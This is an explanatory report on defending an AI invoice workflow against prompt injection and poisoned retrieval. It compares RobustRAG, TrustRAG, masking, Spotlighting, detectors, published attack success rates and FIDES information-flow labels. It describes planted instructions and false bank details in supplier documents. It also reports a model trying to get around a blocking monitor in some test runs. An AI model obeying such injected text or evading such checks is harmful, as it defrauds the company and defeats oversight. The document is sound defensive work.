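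*AGL-1* (2026) proposes logging each search, with the query, the user or agent, the source documents and their versions, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. If a document later turns out to be false, the log shows which tasks used it.

### Answer from passages separately

A standard RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one input, where a single false passage can affect how the model interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which splits the passages into small groups, often of one passage each, and has the model answer from each group separately. It combines the answers to multiple-choice questions by vote. For short written answers, it extracts the keywords from each one, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone.

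Suppose the invoice workflow looks up the number of days allowed for paying a supplier. The correct answer is 30, and an attacker wants the workflow to answer 7. The search returns five passages, but some of the genuine ones don't mention payment terms, so they don't count as votes for either answer.

| Genuine passages that give the answer | One false passage | Two false passages |
|---|---|---|
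| Three | 30 wins, 3 to 1 | 30 wins, 3 to 2 |
| Two | 30 wins, 2 to 1 | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| One | Tie, 1 to 1 | 7 wins, 2 to 1 |

Xiang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let *k′* be the number of false passages, and let *v₁* and *v₂* be the votes for the two most popular answers among the genuine passages that remain. No false text can change the winner if

*v₁ − v₂ > k′*

because each false passage can add only one vote to the runner-up. The runner-up matters when genuine documents disagree. Say that three genuine passages remain, two giving 30 days and one, from an expired contract, giving 14. Two false passages that also give 14 would win by 3 to 2. Had the company removed the expired contract from the index, they could only have tied.

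The guarantee is based on the number of passages, so it holds only if few of them are false. For example, the contract and the purchase order might both give 30 days, while an invoice, its covering e-mail and an old ticket give 7. If each passage gets one vote, 7 wins by 3 to 2. But the supplier wrote all three passages that give 7, so if each author gets one vote, 30 wins by 2 to 1. Splitting documents causes the same problem, since one long invoice can fill several of the five places. A summary that the workflow wrote from the supplier's e-mail shouldn't get its own vote either. The software can group votes by author only if it has kept the record of origin, and an attacker who controls two apparently unrelated accounts would still get two votes. Wu and colleagues also group documents by author when they test whether a decision stays the same after one source is removed.

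Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of which was false. Whatever the false passage contained, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. These figures are minimums, and the attacks actually tested succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with over 90% in some tests without the defence. When five of the ten passages were false, the guarantee disappeared.

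RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in these tests, though another team, using a version that made 11 model calls per question, measured a slowdown of 11 to 12 times. Xiang and colleagues tested it on questions that a single passage can answer and left questions that require combining several passages for future work. Checking an invoice against a purchase order requires combining passages.

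### Filter the passages against each other

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove false passages before the model answers. It first sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their vectors. Texts that an attacker plants for the same question tend to resemble each other, so the system discards a suspiciously tight cluster after checking how many words its passages share. The model then writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It discards passages that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from the source it rates most reliable.

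The clustering needs several false passages to work. When one passage in five was false, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded on 73% of a standard set of questions without a defence, 50% with clustering alone and 9% with the full system. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG. When all five passages were false, the full system still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers must have come largely from what the model had learned in training. Checking passages against that knowledge works for public facts, but it is little help to an accounts department because no model has learned a supplier's current account number.

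In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) retested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, running the same questions with and without each defence. On 100 questions with one false passage each, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses, but the answer appeared in 20 others that had not contained it before, so the total did not change. When the researchers read these responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the new errors, because most of the other responses mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When they used a model to judge the responses, the share rated as endorsing the attacker's answer fell from 35% to 11%. On another set of questions, TrustRAG did slightly worse than the RobustRAG adaptation when the researchers searched for the attacker's words, but clearly better when the model judged endorsement. A company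 comparing these defences needs to know whether a vendor measured how often the false answer was mentioned or how often it was endorsed, and how many correct answers the defence spoiled.

Filtering also removes legitimate documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's clustering rejected about 24% of them. The rate might well be higher in an accounts department, where legitimate invoices from the same supplier often differ only in their dates and amounts.

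### Mask the parts of a page that outsiders wrote

The software's last chance to keep untrusted text from the model is when it inserts retrieved content into the prompt. If a task needs only a supplier's address, the software can fetch that field from the database and leave out the notes beside it. Web pages are harder to filter because an agent that operates a website has to see the page, which mixes the owner's buttons and menus with other people's comments.

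*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. The website's owner marks the regions that contain text the owner can't vouch for. Before the agent sees the page, software replaces each of these regions with a placeholder that has a number and a description, such as "user comment". The agent can still see the layout and use the controls. If it needs something from a hidden region, it sends a question to a quarantined model, a separate model call that reads untrusted content, has no tools and returns a restricted answer. In this system, the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. The software rejects anything else, so an injected instruction can't reach the agent.

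Masking protects the agent's choice of actions as long as the owner is honest and has marked every untrusted region. The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules per site to mark these regions. They also had a model find them from the page's structure alone, with all the text removed. It missed none on Reddit but about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In a test of planted attacks on GitLab, 17% succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with masking. When the researchers deliberately left one dangerous region unmarked, 6% succeeded.

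On ten purpose-built sites, including a bank, an e-mail service and a shop, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The typical task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much with masking, although around 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to process. On GitLab, agents could not finish four of the 41 types of task because those tasks needed free text from a hidden region, such as a contributor's name. Agents could finish them when a user checked and approved the extracted text.

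A company could apply this design to its own ticket system with more confidence than to the open web, since it knows which fields customers fill in. It would still have to deal with false answers from the quarantined model. The researchers describe an agent that looks for a project by asking that model whether each hidden name is the right one. If an attacker's project name causes the model to answer yes, the agent carries out the user's request on the wrong project.

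### Treat memory as part of the store

When an agent saves a note for later runs, it adds a document to the store. The note should meet the same conditions as any other document, because a false note can affect many later tasks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases that often succeeded with few false entries while the agent otherwise behaved normally.

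If the invoice workflow saves a note that a supplier has changed banks, ordinary code should record that the note came from the supplier's e-mail and give the note no more trust than the e-mail. The model shouldn't fill in this record, because the e-mail may have influenced the model. If the workflow had read several sources before saving the note, the note should get the trust level of the least trusted one. The code can also give the note an expiry date and keep it out of searches for payment details.

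*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* argues that users and auditors should be able to see what an agent has stored, why, which future tasks may use it and how to delete it. It presents these as goals for future systems, and verifiable deletion as an open problem. Deletion is difficult because an agent can base new notes on old ones. If the company discovers that the supplier's e-mail was forged, it must find every note and summary based on that e-mail, which is possible only if each one is still labelled with its source. A simpler option is to give the invoice workflow no long-term memory. It would lose little, since the supplier record already holds the facts it needs from one month to the next.

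### When the task depends on the untrusted document

None of these controls can show whether the supplier's new bank details are genuine. The company has to let the invoice into the document store, the record of origin will correctly show that it came from outside, and the search will correctly return it because the workflow is allowed to read it.

Voting doesn't help either. The new account number appears in the e-mail and the attached invoice, which count as one author, while the old number appears in the supplier record and perhaps on a dozen earlier invoices. The old number would always win, so the workflow would reject honest changes of bank as well as fraudulent ones. Masking would hide any instructions in the e-mail, but the workflow would still need the account number, and a fraudster's number has the right format.

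The store can still hold independent evidence, such as the phone number already on file for a supplier, if neither outsiders nor the workflow can edit that supplier's record.

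## Judge what model training, prompts and detectors contribute

The company can reduce the chance that the model will obey instructions hidden in the supplier's invoice. It can choose a model whose developer trained it to resist such instructions, mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, and run detectors on what the model reads and tries to do. Microsoft calls defences like these probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every instance. A deterministic defence, which usually relies on ordinary code, guarantees that a particular attack will fail however the model behaves.

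These measures address injected instructions, and not false statements such as a fraudster's bank details.

### Train the model to rank instructions

Instructions in a model's input can conflict, so developers train models to rank them by source, a ranking they call the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, gives system and developer instructions priority over the user's. Third-party content, such as a web page, should not redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. Under this hierarchy, an employee in the invoice workflow could not overrule the developer's payment rules, and a sentence in the supplier's e-mail would have no authority.

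OpenAI separately tests direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions are in text the model reads, such as an invoice. Models usually do better against direct attacks, but an accounts department is mainly exposed to indirect ones, so it should check which kind a vendor's figure refers to.

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built that sends a model a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The company uses GPT-Red to train its production models, which learn to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

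The developer bears most of the cost. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. The company running the invoice workflow pays none of this directly, but it can't inspect or repair the training, and it has to test the workflow again whenever the developer updates the model. The training may also go too far, so that the model ignores instructions the user wanted it to follow, such as the steps in a supplier's returns procedure.

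### Mark the outside text

A company can add its own protection by using the system message to tell the model not to obey any instructions it finds in a document. Microsoft cites research showing that system messages make injections less likely to work, and it publishes templates for writing these messages.

OpenAI's tests suggest how much a standing instruction can change a model's behaviour, although they did not include injected text. The tests put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, with and without a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, that rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of data leaks hardly changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. A good system message may therefore add less to a model that is already careful.

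An instruction to ignore commands in documents helps only if the model can tell where the documents begin and end. Microsoft's Spotlighting makes this clearer by changing the outside text before the model sees it. It has three modes:

- **Delimiting.** The software puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the document, and the system message tells the model to obey nothing between the markers. Because the marker is random, an attacker can't easily write a fake one to make the document appear to end early.
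- **Datamarking.** The software inserts a special character throughout the document, for example between words. A sentence in the middle of a long contract then still carries a sign that it came from outside.
- **Encoding.** The software converts the document into a standard code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the company's own instructions.

According to Microsoft, the modes differ in how easy they are to build, how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the task. Delimiting changes the document least. Datamarking could put extra characters inside an account number printed in groups of digits, so the software would have to remove them before making a payment. Base64 makes text about a third longer, and a model that decodes one digit wrongly could send the money to the wrong account. The company should compare the modes on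 its own invoices, counting correctly processed invoices as well as blocked attacks.

Spotlighting gave little protection against false payment details when Wang and colleagues tested it. A model can identify an account number as coming from the supplier and still use it, which helps explain the result.

### Screen what goes in and what comes out

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here safe and suspicious. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages, and keeps updating it as new ones appear. It checks text before the main model produces an answer. If it finds an attack, the business's own software has to block the text or respond in some other way. A classifier adds a step for every document and sometimes flags harmless ones.

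Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which checks a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) for signs of an injection. This could catch an attack whose wording looks harmless. But it requires access to the activations, which a company normally doesn't have when it uses somebody else's model over the internet.

Other detectors screen the actions a model requests. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review has a second model check certain commands before they run. If the second model judges a command unsafe, the software blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything similar. This kind of screening can stop a hijack that an input detector missed, because a payment to a stranger looks suspicious even if the invoice that prompted it seemed harmless.

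The agent may still try to carry out a blocked action, however. OpenAI tested what its models did after Auto-review had blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a poorly configured set-up. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block. In the invoice workflow, the payment function should be reachable only through the screen, so that the agent has no other way to make a blocked payment.

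Companies can combine these measures but should estimate the combined effect carefully. If a model follows 1% of injections and a detector misses 1%, multiplying the two rates gives an attack success rate of 0.01%, but this is correct only if the two fail independently. A detector built on a language model similar to the planner's may well miss the same unusual attacks that the planner follows.

### What an alarm from a detector means

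Suppose the company screens 100,000 documents, 10 of which contain an attack. Its detector has 99% recall, meaning it flags 99% of the malicious documents. It also mistakenly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Documents | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Legitimate | 99,990 | 999.9 | 98,990.1 |

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. More generally, if *π* is the share of documents that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged document is malicious is

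*rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))*

With these numbers, only 0.98% of alarms are correct, so about 99 of every 100 are false, even though a vendor could fairly advertise the detector as 99% accurate.

If an employee took three minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 50 hours. If the software rejected every flagged document automatically, about 1,000 legitimate documents would go unprocessed. A false alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 10, and about half of all alarms would then be real. Raising the threshold for an alarm can lower the false alarm rate, but it usually makes the detector miss more attacks.

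Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many business documents contain injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found them in about eight of every million pages on the open web. If incoming documents contained injections at the same rate, a batch of 100,000 would include about one attack, and the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Alarms are more useful when responding to them causes little disruption. For example, the software could process a flagged invoice with the payment and reply tools switched off, and save the result as a draft. A false alarm would then delay the invoice instead of causing it to be rejected.

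### How often attacks succeed against current models

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used a set of 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. These attacks target coding, computer use and tool use, and their aims include data theft and unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 27.0% across the test scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

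Anthropic's figures have improved too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the success rate of attacks after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Browser agents running on Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card, reports that attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. These attacks were adaptive, changing in response to the model, with 200 attempts per scenario.

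The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor. Its November 2026 version covers 22 models. The benchmark adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor ran all the models at medium reasoning effort.

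| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average over attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
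| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | *k* = 5 | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | *k* = 5 | 4.3% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | *k* = 5 | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | *k* = 5 | 10.0% | PromptArmor |

The label *k* = 5 appears to mean five runs of each test. Where the table doesn't mention safeguards, a company should ask the vendor whether they were on, because they can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer through the screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

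OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the tests in their rows. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and its sister model Mythos earlier that month. A company should look up the exact model it uses, since models from the same generation can differ a lot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, more than ten times OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

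The choice of model may matter more than any detector. Success rates in FrontierBreach range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The average was 34.9% across the first 21 models PromptArmor tested.

### Why the figures do not make a ranking

For GPT-6 Astra alone, the rates in the table range from 0.21% to 8.5%. The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time, still well below the 8.5% in the Gray Swan test.

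The rest may come from the attacks themselves. OpenAI's own test uses attacks generated by GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used to train the model. A model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with. The Gray Swan attacks come from outside OpenAI, so they are probably a better guide to how the model would perform against an unfamiliar attacker.

Models can also rank differently on different tests. Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-6 Astra in the Gray Swan results (2.0% against 8.5%) but slightly worse in FrontierBreach (10.0% against 7.6%). The Gray Swan figures come from separate reports by Anthropic and OpenAI, which may not have used the same attacks or safeguards. The FrontierBreach figures have margins of error of about four percentage points, so the difference there could be chance.

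The difference between Fable 5's 2.8% and Mythos 5's 2.6% in the Gray Swan test is too small to mean much. Anthropic treats its safety results for Mythos 5 as applying to Fable 5, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that the two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards. The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

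A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards. Neither setting closely resembles an invoice workflow.

The companies publishing these figures also have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from low attack success rates. PromptArmor sells protection against AI security risks and promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest rates on leading models. These interests don't make the results wrong, but each company chose the attacks behind its headline figure.

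A fairer comparison would change one factor at a time and let the attacks adapt to each model. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes such a method from a 14-model study published in October. Even a fair comparison would not measure a company's own risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure successful attacks in test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

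### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attack e-mail has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table below adds OpenAI's own indirect test results for comparison.

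| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra makes a big difference against an attacker who can send 100 e-mails, but much less against one who can send thousands. Limiting how many messages a new sender can put through the workflow would therefore help protect it, whichever of these models runs it.

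Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would have had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once within 24 tries. The measured success rate without safeguards was only 78.6% after 200 tries. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

The same average success rate can therefore correspond to very different risks. Suppose an attack always works in one workflow out of every 100 and never works in the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, and an attacker who picks one workflow at random and sends the attack 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt instead has a 1% chance of working in every workflow, that chance rises to 63%. Any other mixture of fixed success rates that averages 1% gives a result between these two.

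So an attacker who repeats attempts with fixed odds has at most a 63% chance of success on average, but one who learns from failures can do better. Published defences based on training, prompts and detectors have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. For this reason, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such defences offer no strong security guarantees.

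### How much weight these measures can carry

The case for using model training, prompts and detectors is that they work much better than they used to and reduce task completion only slightly. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them. It also built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task finds instructions on a message board to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. By contrast, Kolluri and colleagues note that deterministic policies have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo.

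The argument against relying on training, prompts and detectors is that a company can't know when the next attack will work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, supports further work on more robust models but considers it insufficient on its own. The paper argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. Kolluri and colleagues observe that many products already work this way. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can read files by itself but asks the user before taking other actions.

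The two positions are compatible, and which should carry more weight depends on how much damage a single successful attack would do. If the invoice workflow receives 50 injected e-mails a year and each has an independent 0.21% chance of hijacking it, the chance of at least one hijack in a year is about 10%. The company could reasonably accept that risk if the workflow can only draft replies for an employee to edit, since the result would be roughly one strange draft every ten years. The same risk is far too high if the workflow can send a six-figure payment without any other check. The actual rate could also be higher, as the Gray Swan results suggest.

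A high-stakes action such as a payment therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A more robust model is still useful even with that check. When ordinary code blocks a hijacked payment, the money is safe but the genuine invoice may remain unpaid. If the model ignores the injected instruction, it can go on to process the invoice.

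## Keep untrusted text away from the choice of action

A well-trained planner ignores most instructions hidden in invoices, but any it follows can change which tool it calls next. The company can prevent this, however the instructions are worded, by building the workflow so that the supplier's text never reaches the planner.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each design limits what the agent can do.

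### From a fixed menu to a quarantined model

The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model matches an employee's request to a fixed menu of actions, such as "show the status of an invoice", and never sees what those actions return. Outsiders' documents can't influence the choice because the model never reads them, but this also means it can't process an invoice. Because the menu is fixed, developers have to anticipate every request when they write it.

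In plan-then-execute, the planner writes a complete list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, and the software runs that list. For an invoice, the list might be to fetch the e-mail, fetch the purchase order, schedule the payment and send a confirmation. Text in the e-mail can't add a step that changes another supplier's record, but it can affect what goes into the planned steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is asked to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the message says but not who receives it. Similarly, the supplier's e-mail could put a false account number into a planned payment. The planner also can't add a step when the e-mail raises something unexpected, such as a disputed delivery.

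The map-reduce design uses a separate model call for each document. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and send them to the accounts department. Each call returns only whether its file is an invoice, and the agent sends the files marked yes. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent, but the file's author could have done that by writing an ordinary invoice. The instructions can't affect how the agent treats the other files. The drawback is that no model reads two documents together, so a task such as spotting duplicate invoices needs ordinary code that compares extracted values.

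In the dual-LLM design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text for the planner, and the software stores its answer in a named variable. The planner can use the name, for example as the recipient of an e-mail, without seeing the contents. Ordinary software inserts the real value when it runs the tool call. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, traces this design to his April 2023 proposal. The drawback is that the planner can't detect an odd answer.

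In code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses, the planner writes a short program that calls tools and quarantined models, and the software runs it. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return.

The last design, context minimisation, removes text from the model's input once the workflow no longer needs it. If a supplier asks when an invoice is due, the software can turn the question into a database query and delete the supplier's words before a model writes the reply. The model then can't respond to anything the query left out.

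Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining these designs. They present ten case studies but don't measure attack or completion rates. In the case study on screening CVs, a separate model call turns each CV into fixed fields, such as years of experience, and the software ranks the results. A candidate can no longer tell the model to reject everybody else, but can still exaggerate their own experience.

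### Labels for trust and for readers

Developers have to apply these designs to each workflow separately. Information-flow control is more general. The software labels data, carries the labels along as the workflow uses the data, and checks them in ordinary code before an action runs. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES that works this way.

Each label has two parts. The trust part is either trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*). The reader part is the set of people who may read the data. When the workflow produces something from two pieces of data, the software works out the new label with the join rule:

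*(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)*

Here *t₁* and *t₂* are the trust parts, *R₁* and *R₂* are the sets of readers, and *t₁ ⊔ t₂* is trusted only if both *t₁* and *t₂* are. So a result is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with two e-mails. Alex asks an assistant to deal with his unanswered messages. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the assistant has read both messages, the readers of anything it writes are

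*{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}*

The software therefore won't let the assistant on its own send the reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the result would have been *{Alex, Marco}* and the assistant could have sent it. The labels here prevent a leak that the assistant could cause just by trying to help, without anyone attacking it.

The rule is cautious because it counts everything the model has read, including text that made no difference to the answer. A language model mixes all its inputs, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating their effects as an open research challenge. Costa and colleagues mention one method that finds which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone, so that the new response can carry a less restrictive label. FIDES applies the cautious rule instead.

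The rule covers summaries too, as Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, state explicitly for their own system of that name.

### Two policies

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential action may run only if the call, meaning both the decision to make it and the values in it, is trusted.
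- **Permitted flow.** Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. If the data has readers *S* and the message has recipients *R*, the software requires *R ⊆ S*.

The permitted-flow policy by itself only limits what an attacker can learn, so an injected instruction could still hijack the planner and make it delete a record or send a misleading message that contains nothing private. The trusted-action policy, used alone, still allows disclosure when a trusted user asks for it. This can be reasonable, since an employee who tells the workflow to send a contract to an outside auditor presumably means to disclose it.

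In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed an e-mail if it satisfied either policy, but required a trusted decision for payments. The invoice workflow should require replies to satisfy both policies, because an employee who asks it to process the day's invoices has not decided to reveal anything.

With an ordinary planner, these policies soon block most work. Once the planner reads the supplier's e-mail, the conversation history becomes untrusted, and so does every decision it makes afterwards. The policies then stop it from scheduling a payment, even one the employee asked for. FIDES avoids this by controlling what the planner sees.

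### Hide the text and ask restricted questions

FIDES handles an untrusted document in five steps.

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its fields. An e-mail's body might be untrusted, for example, while the time at which the company's server received it is trusted.
2. The software compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. If adding a field would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores that field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible.
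3. The planner can put the variable's name in a tool call. Just before the policy check, the software replaces the name with the stored value and its label.
4. If the planner needs something from the hidden text, it sends a question to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable, with a label joined from everything the quarantined model read.
5. If the planner has to see the answer in order to choose its next action, it can ask the software to reveal the variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label.

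Revealing a whole e-mail in the fifth step would again let untrusted text influence the choice of action. The planner can therefore specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. The software enforces this through constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only tokens that fit the required form. FIDES records the form in the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

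Short answers can be trusted because they carry too little information to hold an instruction. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice from four options carries at most two. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but it can only send the workflow down a route that the company has already allowed.

The safety of restricted text is harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read outside documentation as a list of function names, each up to 30 characters long. Willison doubts that this is safe, since a creative attacker might write a name that works as an instruction. Thirty lower-case letters can carry about 141 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no. For invoices, a choice from a fixed list or a number in a fixed format is safer than a short comment.

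Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, this version hides every untrusted result from the planner. Developers can switch the hiding off and rely on the policies alone, which makes the agent easier to debug and saves the cost of a second model. But the planner then reads the outside text, which makes the rest of the run untrusted.

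### Tasks with known steps and tasks that depend on what the text says

Whether the system can still complete a task depends on whether the planner has to learn anything from the hidden text. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the documents contain. For example, to forward the three latest e-mails to a colleague, the planner fetches the messages and passes the variable holding them to the sending tool without reading it. Summarising the messages first adds a call to the quarantined model, but the steps are still known in advance.

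A task is data dependent if the right steps vary with the content. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check the three e-mails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner first calls the quarantined model to check for a request, with yes or no as the only possible outputs, and reads the result. This is the only bit of information the planner receives from the e-mails. If the result is yes, the planner calls the quarantined model again to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

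Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand. The table gives each group as a percentage of the tasks in that setting.

| Setting | Known steps, nobody needs to read the text | Known steps, quarantined model reads the text | Steps depend on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail and calendar | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

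The banking tasks are the closest to accounts work, and nearly half of them depend on the text. Many involve opening a file and following its instructions. An accounts department can move some of its work into the known-steps columns by making narrower requests. "Pay this supplier's invoice if it matches the purchase order" leaves the planner far less to discover than "deal with today's e-mails".

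### Follow the invoice through the labels

Suppose an employee asks the workflow to handle the invoice with the new bank details. Only staff can change account numbers in the company's supplier record, so the number there is trusted. The software hides only untrusted data, as in the tests by Costa and colleagues.

| Data | Trust | Who may read it | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Anyone | The text |
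| Supplier's e-mail and invoice | Untrusted | Accounts, the supplier | Variable names |
| Kind of message, from a list of four | Untrusted, two bits | Accounts, the supplier | The answer |
| Account number in the e-mail | Untrusted | Accounts, the supplier | A variable name |
| Account number in the supplier record | Trusted | Accounts, the supplier | The number |
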